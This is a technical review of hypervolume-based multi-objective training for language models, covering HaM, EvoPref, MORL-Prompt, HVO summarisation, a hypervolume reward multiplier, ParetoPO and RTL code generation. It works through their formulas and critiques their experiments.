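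$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, r_j(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

A policy does well on this measure if it gives high probability to the responses that score well on objective $j$. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so if the rewards are non-negative, $\mathcal{L}_j$ is at most zero, and values closer to zero are better. HaM then converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with a constant $z$:

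$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_j(\theta) = \max\left\{1 + \frac{\mathcal{L}_j(\theta)}{z},\; 0\right\}.$$

Each of the $K$ policies now has a vector of $J$ scores, and the objective is the hypervolume of these $K$ vectors above zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of prompts and responses from the dataset.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $K$ policies gives to each response.
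3. Average the reward-weighted log-probabilities over the batch and convert them to scores.
4. Compute the hypervolume of the $K$ score vectors by inclusion-exclusion.
5. Change the parameters of all the policies together in the direction that increases it.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not implement the cheaper estimate from random directions that they proposed for large $K$.

In HaM, $z$ determines the reference point, which is not a separate parameter. A score of zero corresponds to $\mathcal{L}_j = -z$, so the reference point is at $-z$ on every objective. The choice of $z$ therefore affects which trade-offs HaM selects. For example, if a single policy has log-likelihoods of −60 and −40, setting $z = 500$ gives scores of 0.88 and 0.92, and the hypervolume gradient weights the two objectives almost equally. With $z = 65$, the scores are 0.08 and 0.38, and the first objective gets 83% of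 the weight. With $z = 55$, the first score is cut off at zero, so the hypervolume is zero and the policy gets no gradient.

The proof of HaM's accuracy guarantee requires $z$ to be at least as large as the largest possible term in the average. Long responses raise this minimum because their probabilities are very low. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a log-probability of −230, so $z$ might have to be in the hundreds. Such a large $z$ amounts to a distant reference point, which favours the ends of the front when there are several policies.

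The likelihoods can also reverse the usual effect of hypervolume, which is to give more weight to whichever objective is behind. Suppose a policy gives every response in the data a log-probability of −50, and the responses average 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The log-likelihoods are then −40 and −10. With $z = 100$, the scores are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, so helpfulness gets 60% of the weight. It appears to be behind only because the data contain so many helpful responses, each of which adds a negative term. A developer could reduce the problem by giving each objective its own $z$, for example one proportional to its average reward.

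HaM's objective also lacks the successive fronts that Deist and colleagues used to keep training dominated networks, so a strictly dominated policy gets no gradient, at least for the parameters it doesn't share with other policies.

### One transformer with several heads

Training five full language models would take five times the memory of one. HaM instead uses one transformer with $K$ output heads. The transformer turns the text so far into an internal representation, and each head converts that representation into its own probabilities for the next token, which define a policy. Deist and colleagues had expected that networks could share layers this way, but they trained separate networks for simplicity.

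Mukherjee and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the transformer's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The heads share these matrices, and training updates both together. A dominated head's behaviour may therefore still change, because training the other heads keeps changing the representation it receives.

Training this design takes little compute because the dataset is fixed. All five heads score the same responses, so the transformer processes each response only once. If the heads had to generate their own responses during training, their texts would soon differ, and each would need separate processing. Because the heads share a transformer, they can differ less than five separate models could, and the experiments did not test how much this narrows the range of trade-offs.

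### Likelihood is not reward

HaM's objective measures how well the policy imitates existing responses that have high rewards. This differs from what developers usually want, which is a high average reward for the responses the policy itself produces.

Suppose a prompt has two equally common responses in the data, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that always gives the first response has the highest average reward, 0.9. The reward-weighted log-likelihood is highest for a policy that gives the responses in proportion to their rewards, 90% and 10% of the time, which has an average reward of 0.82. The policy that always gives the first response has a reward-weighted log-likelihood of minus infinity, because it gives the second response zero probability, and its HaM score is zero.

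In general, let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the frequency of response $y$ in the data for prompt $x$. If the policy can represent any distribution, the one that maximises a weighted sum of the log-likelihoods is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid x) \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, r_j(x,y).$$

The logarithm is concave, so the convexity argument for weighted sums applies here too, and every Pareto-optimal trade-off between the log-likelihoods has this form for some weights. If capacity is unlimited, HaM can therefore only find policies that maximising a weighted sum of the same log-likelihoods could also find.

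The formula also shows how narrow this range is. For each prompt, $\pi_w$ is a mixture of the policies that are best for each single objective. For the earlier responses A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.45, 0.45) and C = (0.1, 0.9), if they are equally common in the data, the results are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best log-likelihood on the first objective | 62% | 31% | 7% | (0.71, 0.26) |
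| Best equally weighted sum | 34% | 31% | 34% | (0.48, 0.48) |
| Best log-likelihood on the second objective | 7% | 31% | 62% | (0.26, 0.71) |

The true front for average rewards runs from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) and passes through (0.5, 0.5). The policies in the table cover only the middle of this front and lie slightly below it.

There is a reasonable defence of the log-likelihood. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Setting $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ shows that, with non-negative rewards, the policy's average reward satisfies

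$$R_j(\pi_\theta) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_j(\theta) + C_j,$$

where $C_j$ does not depend on the policy. Raising the log-likelihood therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is exact when the policy matches the data and gets looser as the policy moves away. A developer could make up for this by repeatedly generating new responses and training on them. In the two-response example, a second full round would raise the better response from 90% to nearly 99%.

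The average reward itself can also be estimated from fixed data, as Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) did in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization*, a forerunner of HaM. Branislav Kveton is an author of both papers. Their motivating example is improving a film-recommendation service's policy using old records. If the old policy recommended a film 10% of the time and the new one would recommend it 50% of the time, each record of that recommendation counts five times. They estimated every policy's average rewards in this way and trained $K$ policies together to maximise the hypervolume of the estimates.

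A few records with large ratios can dominate such estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore subtracted a margin of error from each estimate, so that training would avoid policies that looked good only because there was little data about them. On standard test functions, this recovered more hypervolume than the plain estimates. For language models, the ratios are much more extreme. If training makes each token of a 100-token response only 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable. A log-likelihood avoids these ratios, which may be the best practical reason why HaM uses one.

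Alizadeh and colleagues also tested gradient ascent, which the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not cover. Gradient ascent achieved a higher hypervolume than greedy selection from 1,000 random policies. This is some evidence for gradient ascent, but the test problems were small, with simple policies and 20 possible actions.

### What a batch of eight can measure

Each HaM training step estimates the hypervolume from a batch of $B$ examples. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error of this estimate is at most

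$$\frac{JKL}{z}\sqrt{\frac{\log(JK/\delta)}{2B}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible size of a single reward-weighted log-probability and $z$ is at least $L$. The proof first bounds the error of the volume by the sum of the errors in all $JK$ scores, a step that Alizadeh and colleagues had also used. It then applies a standard bound on the error of an average.

The experiments used batches of eight. With $J = 2$, $K = 5$, $z = L$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is then about 5.7. The hypervolume is always between 0 and 1, so this guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 26,500 examples per batch, more than five times the 5,000 prompts used for the initial training. The proof also leaves out a factor of two for errors in both directions, and including it makes both the 5.7 and the 26,500 slightly larger. A larger $z$ lowers the bound, but it also shrinks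 the differences between the policies' scores, so the policies are no easier to tell apart.

Training can still succeed when the bound guarantees nothing, because the bound covers the worst case and small errors in many steps can cancel out. But some of the error is bias, which does not cancel. Suppose there are two equally common examples and one policy, which scores (1, 0) on the first example and (0, 1) on the second. Its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), with a volume of 0.25. A batch of one example always has a volume of zero. Batches of eight have an average volume of 0.219, so they underestimate the true volume by one eighth on average. If the policy does well on both objectives for the same examples, batches overestimate the volume instead. A weighted sum has no such bias, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

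Deist and colleagues discussed the choice between maximising the average of the hypervolumes for single examples and maximising the hypervolume of the averages. HaM would do the first with batches of one and the second with very large batches. Batches of eight give something in between, so the batch size affects which trade-offs HaM favours as well as how noisy its training is.

### The experiments

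Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM on OPT-350m and OPT-6.7B, language models that Meta released in 2022 with about 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained both on 5,000 random prompts with existing responses, which they call offline training. They also trained the smaller model online, in two further rounds that each added 500 prompts with newly generated responses that scored well on at least one objective.

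The experiments compared HaM, with five heads, against two baselines. The first, RiC, puts desired reward scores into the prompt. The second trained a separate model for each of five weight vectors, which ranged from all the weight on one objective to all on the other. Each model maximised a weighted sum of the same normalised log-likelihoods as HaM. For the task with three objectives, both baselines used ten weight vectors.

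Three tasks had two objectives each. In two of them, the model answered questions from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and had to be either harmless and helpful or harmless and humorous. In the third, it had to summarise Reddit posts faithfully and without invented facts. The fourth task combined harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Separate reward models, several of them based on GPT-2, scored the responses.

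Mukherjee and colleagues say that one method dominates another if every point on the second method's front is dominated by some point on the first's. They compared the methods by counting such cases instead of reporting hypervolumes. This table shows which baselines HaM dominated:

| Task | OPT-350m, offline | OPT-6.7B, offline | OPT-350m, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | both | weighted sum only | neither |
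| Harmless, humorous | both | both | both |
| Faithful, no invented facts | RiC only | RiC only | weighted sum only |
| Harmless, helpful, humorous | both | neither | both |

HaM dominated both baselines in six of the twelve comparisons, and each baseline separately in eight. In the first task's online comparison, no method dominated another. With three objectives on OPT-6.7B, all the fronts crossed. Fronts can still differ in useful ways where HaM did not dominate, as in the first task, where HaM reached the highest helpfulness.

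HaM's advantage was smaller on the larger model. Counting each baseline separately, HaM beat the baseline in seven of eight offline comparisons on OPT-350m and four of eight on OPT-6.7B. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the advantage to grow with model size. When Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the rewards of all the front points in the three-objective task, HaM was generally better than RiC but only comparable to or slightly better than the weighted sum.

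They also looked at the five heads separately and found that the heads covered different trade-offs. Increasing the number of policies on OPT-350m improved the front slightly, and the front for eight policies clearly dominated the one for four. Part of this improvement is automatic, because eight policies give twice as many points to choose the best from.

The published responses are mixed evidence of these trade-offs. Given a question about how to reach a celebrity, one head continued the conversation while another responded with cautious questions, and on some prompts one head gave dangerous answers that another avoided. For summaries, the heads look more like they differ in quality. One Reddit user described a month-old relationship with someone they had known for two years. One head's summary gave the length of the relationship as two years, while another's stayed closer to the post.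 In both of the published summary examples, the more faithful head also invented less, so it was better on both objectives.

### Points that mix policies and prompts

The larger problem with the experiments is that each plotted point represents one policy's average rewards on a single cluster of prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues followed the evaluation procedure from the RiC paper, grouping 200 prompts into clusters and evaluating every policy on every cluster. The front consists of the best of the resulting points.

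A single policy can therefore have a broad front without giving users a choice of trade-offs. Suppose it scores (0.8, 0.3) on questions about cooking and (0.3, 0.8) on questions about medicine. Neither point dominates the other, so both are on the front. But a user who wants its cooking answers to be more harmless has no other option, because the policy offers only one trade-off for those questions.

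The procedure can also rank methods in the wrong order, because the front keeps only the best clusters and low scores on the rest don't count. For example, say policy P scores (0.9, 0.9) on the easiest of five equally large clusters and (0.1, 0.1) on the other four, while policy Q scores (0.8, 0.8) on all five. P's front is the single point (0.9, 0.9), which dominates Q's front, even though P averages 0.26 on each objective and Q averages 0.8.

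HaM's results may still be right, since all three methods faced the same clusters and a method that is better throughout would also win under this procedure. But the plots cannot show whether HaM gained by offering more varied policies, by producing better ones, or by doing especially well on a few clusters. Averaging each policy's scores over all 200 prompts would give one point per policy, which is what a developer who has to choose a single policy needs. Deist and colleagues avoided the problem by computing a separate front for each example and averaging the hypervolumes.

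If HaM does produce better policies than the weighted sum, its objective alone is unlikely to be the reason. Both methods use the same log-likelihoods, and the best solutions for HaM also maximise some weighted sum of them. The difference could come from the weights implied by HaM's solutions, from the shared transformer learning from all five policies at once, or from the mismatch between likelihood and reward. Training five heads on the five fixed weightings with the same shared transformer would separate the effect of sharing from that of hypervolume.

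### Populations of policies since HaM

No one seems to have independently replicated HaM, and the OPT models it was tested on are now more than four years old. They generated at most 128 tokens when answering questions and 48 when summarising. Current assistants start from far more capable models and go through much more training, so a small advantage on OPT is weak evidence of how HaM would perform on them.

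*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which uses evolutionary search, is the closest later test of hypervolume on a set of language-model policies. It evolved a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each of which turns the base model into a different policy. In every generation, all the adapters answered the same 256 prompts, and automatic scorers rated the responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The algorithm then kept good and varied adapters, changed them at random and sometimes combined two of them. It therefore judged policies by their responses, which HaM does not do during training.

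One baseline was SMS-EMOA, the 2005 method that discards the solution with the smallest hypervolume contribution. All methods had the same computing budget, and the figures are medians of 30 runs. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt clusters on which a method was more than 60% accurate.

| Method | How it selects adapters | Hypervolume | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | One fixed weighted sum | 0.71 | 72.5% |
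| MOEA/D | 32 weightings with a Tchebycheff score | 0.80 | 76.9% |
| SMS-EMOA | Hypervolume contribution | 0.82 | 78.2% |
| EvoPref | Dominance and distance from other solutions | 0.84 | 82.5% |

Selecting by hypervolume gave a slightly larger hypervolume than using 32 different weightings, which mildly supports the idea. Surprisingly, EvoPref got the largest hypervolume without selecting for it. Guo and colleagues suggest that hypervolume alone does not capture the irregular distribution of good solutions.

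The comparison does not establish this, because EvoPref also had an archive of the best adapter found in each region of the reward space. The final archives held 187 adapters on average, while SMS-EMOA kept a population of 32. Adding solutions can never reduce hypervolume. Without its archive, EvoPref's hypervolume fell to 0.79, below that of SMS-EMOA. A fairer test would give both methods an archive and compare the same number of adapters from each.

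Another reason for caution is that published descriptions of EvoPref differ. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes it as built on Llama-3-8B, run for 200 generations on 52,000 preference pairs, and optimised for reward and behavioural diversity. Guo and colleagues report using Mistral-7B, 50 generations, 170,000 pairs and three objectives. These may be two versions of the system, but the results need an independent check before anyone relies on small differences between the methods.

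Other researchers train a single policy instead of a set. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that serving many preferences with separate models requires a training run and a copy of the model for each. It trains one model that takes the preferred objective weights as an input, so it can serve any weighting without further training. Lu and colleagues also train a single policy, but use hypervolume to adjust its rewards during training.

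## Hypervolume as a reward for training one model

A single policy has only one vector of average rewards, so there is no set of policies whose hypervolume a developer could increase. Methods that train one model therefore apply hypervolume to other points: sentences the model has just sampled, checkpoints from earlier in training, or answers the model has already given to the same request. The choice of points determines what the model is rewarded for. In two of these methods, hypervolume has almost no influence on the trade-off between objectives.

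### The volume of sampled sentences

In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write five-token prompts for GPT-2, which received each prompt with a sentence of modern English and had to rewrite the sentence in Shakespeare's style. Training changed only a network of 3.1 million parameters on top of a frozen language model. For each sentence, this network proposed eight prompts, and GPT-2 generated 128 outputs per prompt. Automatic scorers rated each output for keeping the original content, Shakespearean style and positive sentiment. A prompt's reward was the hypervolume of all its outputs' scores, with the reference point at zero.

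They compared this reward with three alternatives: the plain average of the scores; the expected product, which multiplies each output's scores together and then averages over the outputs; and the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for an update that improves every objective at once. They repeated the comparison on German-to-English translation with a small T5 model, scoring each translation for similarity in meaning to a reference translation, word sequences shared with that reference (BLEU), and positive sentiment.

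| Task | Reward | Content | Style or BLEU | Sentiment | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 30.9 |
| Style | Expected product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| Style | Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 32.4 |
| Style | MGDA | 22.4 | 66.5 | 38.1 | 31.2 |
| Translation | Average | 32.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| Translation | Expected product | 33.0 | 31.7 | 46.5 | 66.0 |
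| Translation | Hypervolume | 31.2 | 30.5 | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| Translation | MGDA | 31.5 | 31.9 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

(The product scores have their own scale, so they are comparable only within a task.)

On style transfer, training on the average gave strong style but lost most of the content. Hypervolume gave a better balance, and the expected product a better one still. In one style-transfer output, "good deeds" replaced "crimes". On translation, hypervolume did worse than the plain average on both measures of translation quality and better only on sentiment, so it would serve most users of a translator worse.

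Jafari and colleagues concluded that the expected product captures balance best. Their comparison favours it somewhat, because they chose each method's checkpoint by its product score. But there is also good reason to expect hypervolume to do worse here, because a single lucky output can supply nearly all of the volume. Suppose there are two objectives and each prompt has 128 outputs. If one of a prompt's outputs scores (0.9, 0.9) and the rest score (0.1, 0.1), its hypervolume is 0.81. A prompt whose outputs all score (0.8, 0.8) gets only 0.64, although nearly every user would be better off with it. The expected products, 0.016 and 0.64, correctly rank the second prompt higher.

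Hypervolume also rewards variety among the outputs. The three responses used as examples earlier, A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.45, 0.45) and C = (0.1, 0.9), together cover an area of 0.2925, while any number of copies of B cover 0.2025. A prompt that produces all three therefore gets a higher reward than one that always produces B. The expected product is higher for the second prompt, at 0.2025 against 0.1275. The variety is useful if someone looks through the 128 outputs and picks one, but not if the user sees a single random output.

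### The volume of one response

The product of one response's scores is the volume of its own box, the same product that Nash proposed for bargaining. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, used it in place of the weighted sum in GRPO. They call their method hypervolume optimisation, or HVO. For each document, the model writes a group of eight summaries. Let $r_{ij}$ be the score of summary $i$ on objective $j$. With the default settings, the reward is

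$$R_i = \prod_{j} \min\Big(0.99,\;\; r_{ij} - \min_{l} r_{lj} + 0.1\Big),$$

where the inner minimum runs over the group. The reference point therefore lies 0.1 below the group's lowest score on each objective. GRPO then standardises these rewards within the group. The results are called advantages, and they determine how strongly training favours each response.

With A, B and C as the group, the lowest score on each objective is 0.1, so the reference point is at (0, 0). The table compares the product with an equally weighted sum:

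| Response | Weighted sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.71 | 0.0900 | −0.71 |
| B | 0.45 | −1.41 | 0.2025 | +1.41 |
| C | 0.50 | +0.71 | 0.0900 | −0.71 |

The advantages are exactly opposite, so the weighted sum makes B less probable and the product makes it more probable. Like the earlier minimum, the product applies to each response separately. This makes sense for summaries, because a reader wants a single summary to be both fluent and faithful.

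HVO computes each summary's volume separately, without subtracting what the other summaries cover. Two identical summaries both get the full reward, so HVO doesn't encourage the model to produce summaries with different trade-offs.

As mentioned earlier, measuring from the group's lowest scores means that one poor response can change the trade-off. Suppose summary P scores (0.9, 0.6) and summary Q scores (0.7, 0.8). If the third summary in the group scores (0.7, 0.6), P and Q tie with products of 0.03. If it scores (0.2, 0.6) instead, Q has the larger product, 0.18 to 0.08. If it scores (0.7, 0.1), those two products are reversed and P's is larger. Larger groups make the lowest scores somewhat more predictable, but a group of eight is still small.

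Song and colleagues used UniEval, an automatic evaluator, to score coherence, consistency with the source document, fluency and relevance. Training on these scores alone made the summaries progressively shorter, so the team added a length reward. This reward is $1/(1 + (x/16)^2)$, where $x$ is the difference between a summary's compression ratio (the document's length divided by the summary's) and the average ratio for human summaries. It is 1 when the ratios match, falls only slightly to 0.94 when they differ by 4, and falls to 0.5 when they differ by 16.

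They trained Qwen2.5 7B on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on US bills from the BillSum dataset. "GRPO" in the table means ordinary GRPO with equal weights.

| Dataset | Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum | No further training | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| BillSum | GRPO | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
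| BillSum | HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | No further training | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | GRPO | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

On the bills, ordinary GRPO improved fluency but made the summaries less consistent with their sources, while HVO improved both. HVO also had the higher mean across the four scores on both datasets. Ordinary GRPO should have been maximising an equally weighted sum of these scores, so its lower mean suggests that its training was unfinished, unless it gained enough on the length reward to compensate. Changing the reward may therefore have helped mainly by making learning easier.

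Song and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Under HVO, scores within a group stayed varied for longer, which they say gives a stronger training signal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread does not by itself make the updates larger, but it does leave more differences to learn from. Their published tables don't separate the effects of the product and the length reward, so the explanation remains a guess.

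The model also had a higher mean score than GPT-4, which got 0.904 on the bills and 0.921 on the news. This comparison is weak because the HVO model was trained on UniEval's scores and GPT-4 was not. Human ratings would be a better test of whether the summaries improved.

### The volume added by a checkpoint

Lu and colleagues measure the volume of successive versions of the same model. The developer first chooses weights for the objectives, and these stay fixed. Training also keeps a buffer of validation scores, which starts with those of the untrained model. Each step then works as follows:

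1. The model answers 64 questions, eight times each.
2. Every answer gets a weighted sum of its rewards, which is then multiplied by a number $c$.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model with these rewards.
4. The updated model answers the validation questions, giving a new vector of average scores.
5. Let $\Delta$ be the hypervolume that this vector adds to the buffer. The multiplier for the next step is $c = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta)$, and the vector joins the buffer if $\Delta$ is positive.

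The function $\tanh(\Delta)$ is close to $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is small and never exceeds 1. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the reference point is zero, $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1, so $c$ ranges from 0.5 to 1.64. Contributions near 1 are unlikely once the buffer holds a few good checkpoints. A contribution of 0.01 gives a $c$ of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 given for no progress. Lu and colleagues set the lower limit at 0.5 because, when rewards fell to zero, answers grew longer and accuracy got worse. They tried four formulas for the multiplier and found this one the most stable.

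The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of competition problems. Answers were rewarded for accuracy if they matched the correct result, for conciseness if they were short compared with earlier answers, and for clarity if they contained explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The next table gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over each run's non-dominated checkpoints. REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler alternatives to GRPO.

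| Algorithm | Weights | Fixed weights only | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO | Balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO | Efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy-focused | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE | Balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
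| REINFORCE | Efficiency-focused | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO | Accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO | Balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO | Efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

The runs with the multiplier had better averages on all three measures in four of the nine comparisons, and higher accuracy in seven. Training was hardly any faster. The average number of steps needed to reach the front fell from 66.5 to 64.0 with GRPO, but rose from 63.8 to 65.5 with REINFORCE and from 61.1 to 62.5 with RLOO.

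### Why the multiplier cannot steer the trade-off

Every answer's weighted sum in a training step is multiplied by the same number, $c$. This doesn't change which answers have higher sums, so the developer's weights alone determine which answers training favours.

In GRPO, the multiplier has no effect even on the size of the update. Write $s_i$ for the weighted sum of answer $i$. Then

$$\frac{c\,s_i - \mathrm{mean}(c\,s)}{\mathrm{std}(c\,s)} = \frac{c\,\big(s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)\big)}{c\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}.$$

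The $c$ cancels, apart from a negligible effect if the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, in which case $c$ would remain. Lu and colleagues trained with verl, a public software library, and don't discuss this cancellation or mention changing the usual formula. If they kept the division, the GRPO rows compare two runs of the same algorithm, and both the gain from 0.832 to 0.850 and the fall from 0.832 to 0.825 would be due to chance.

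Variation of that size is plausible. With REINFORCE, runs with identical settings converged at such different rates that Lu and colleagues repeated each run three times and reported the fastest to converge. They did not see this variation with the other algorithms. But the table has no error estimates, so it is hard to tell how meaningful any of the differences are.

REINFORCE and RLOO in their basic forms don't divide by the standard deviation, so the multiplier changes the weight of the rewards relative to any KL penalty. Maximising $c\,s - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same as maximising $s - (\beta/c) D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so halving $c$ has the effect of doubling $\beta$ for that step. The multiplier also changes the size of the update, though optimisers such as Adam would weaken this effect because they rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients.

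Even this influence comes one step late. When an update produces a checkpoint with a positive contribution, the larger multiplier applies to the next batch of answers, not to the answers that led to the improvement. Lu and colleagues noticed that balanced weights produced higher multipliers but worse results, and attributed this to overly aggressive updates. That explanation may hold for REINFORCE, the algorithm they examined, but it cannot account for GRPO's results if the multiplier cancels.

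### Changing the weights instead

The other method that Lu and colleagues propose does change the trade-off during training, but uses no hypervolume. Let $J_i$ be the average reward on objective $i$, and $\nabla J_i$ its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model raise that reward fastest. The method calculates an influence for each objective,

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle,$$

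where the brackets denote the dot product. It then multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how quickly they change.

Suppose the gradients for accuracy and clarity both have length 1 and point the same way, while the gradient for conciseness has length 0.5 and is at right angles to them. Their influences are 2, 2 and 0.25. If the weights start equal and $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, one step changes them to 35%, 35% and 30%. An objective gains weight when the model still has much to learn on it, or when improving it also improves the others. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 20%, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

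Lu and colleagues recommend the method when nobody has stated a preference, but it has a built-in one. The formula is derived by finding the weights that would most increase the unweighted sum of all the objectives after the next update, so one point on any reward counts the same as one point on any other. Multiplying a reward by 10 would multiply the part of its influence that comes from its own gradient by 100. Adding a second reward model that agrees with an existing one would also increase the weight of both.

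The results are more consistent than those for the multiplier. With REINFORCE, the method reached an accuracy of 0.802 with 1,202 tokens, while the most accurate of the three fixed weightings reached 0.764 with 1,375. With RLOO, its answers were shorter and clearer than under any fixed weighting, but its accuracy was 0.820, below the best fixed result of 0.830. The method saved 6.1 steps on average over the three algorithms, but each step required more computation because the method needs a separate gradient for each objective. Even using gradients from only the middle layers, training took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method.

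### Smoothing the signal and ranking by dominance

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multiplier to models that can call a search engine or run Python code. The two objectives of its method, ParetoPO, are a correct answer and few tool calls. The efficiency reward is $\exp(-0.7\,n)$, where $n$ is the number of calls beyond the fewest used so far in any successful attempt at the question. One extra call reduces the reward from 1 to 0.50, and two reduce it to 0.25.

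Tool use makes the results of a single step noisy, so ParetoPO replaces the latest hypervolume contribution with a running average:

$$\bar\Delta_t = 0.5\,\bar\Delta_{t-1} + 0.5\,\Delta_t.$$

If a contribution of 0.04 follows a long period without progress and no further contributions come after it, the average goes from 0.02 to 0.01 to 0.005. The rest of the formula is unchanged, with weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on efficiency. All responses in a step still share the multiplier, and the algorithm is again GRPO, so standardising the rewards would remove the smoothed signal just as it removes the original one.

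This also undermines the theory behind the first stage. Li and colleagues prove that the stage eventually covers all supported points of the Pareto front, assuming that training explores every combination of weights and comes close to the optimum for each. But multiplying a fixed weighted sum by a changing number explores only one combination. Training may pass through various trade-offs on its way to the optimum, but it is not guaranteed to get close to the best model for other weights.

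After one pass through the data, ParetoPO switches to a reward based on dominance, which doesn't measure any volume. It sorts the responses to each question into successive fronts, gives every response in a better front a higher advantage than any in a worse one, and uses the developer's weights to rank responses within a front. In a group of A, B, C and a fourth response D = (0.4, 0.4), the first front contains A, B and C, and D comes last because B dominates it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the advantages are 2.25 for A, 1.84 for B, 1.75 for C and 1 for D. This stage can change which responses training favours, since a weighted sum might rank D above C.

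With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ParetoPO answered 80.0% of MATH500 problems correctly, using 0.9 tool calls on average. A model trained only for accuracy got 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and the best baseline that also rewarded efficiency got 74.0% with 1.3. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO got 50.1% with 0.9 calls, compared with 44.4% and 1.0 for the best baseline.

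The ablation, in which Li and colleagues removed parts of the method, suggests that hypervolume contributed little of this:

| Version of ParetoPO | MATH500 accuracy | Tool calls | Natural Questions accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.0 | 0.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Fixed weights, no multiplier | 79.1 | 0.9 | 47.3 | 0.9 |
| No first stage | 78.5 | 0.9 | 47.0 | 0.9 |
| No Pareto ranking | 77.0 | 1.0 | 46.9 | 1.0 |
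| No second stage | 76.3 | 1.1 | 46.1 | 1.0 |

The Natural Questions figures are for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the multiplier lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset and left the number of tool calls unchanged to one decimal place. On MATH500, the drop was four or five problems out of 500. Changing the developer's weights had a much larger effect. Moving them from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8) reduced MATH500 accuracy from 80.0% to 71.5% and tool calls from 0.9 to 0.6.

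### The volume added by each new answer

Hypervolume can influence the trade-off only if its reward differs between responses to the same prompt. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) achieve this in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* by having one model write several answers in turn. The model designs digital circuits in register transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data move between a circuit's storage elements. A good circuit uses little power, has a short delay and takes up little area, but improving one of these often worsens another.

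The model receives the specification, the circuits it has already produced and their measurements, then writes another circuit. A simulator checks that the circuit works, and design software estimates its power, delay and area. The score on each objective is the reference circuit's value divided by the new circuit's, so a score of 2 for delay means half the reference delay. The reward is 0 if the circuit fails the check and otherwise 1 plus the hypervolume it adds to the earlier circuits, measured from zero, with rewards capped at 3.

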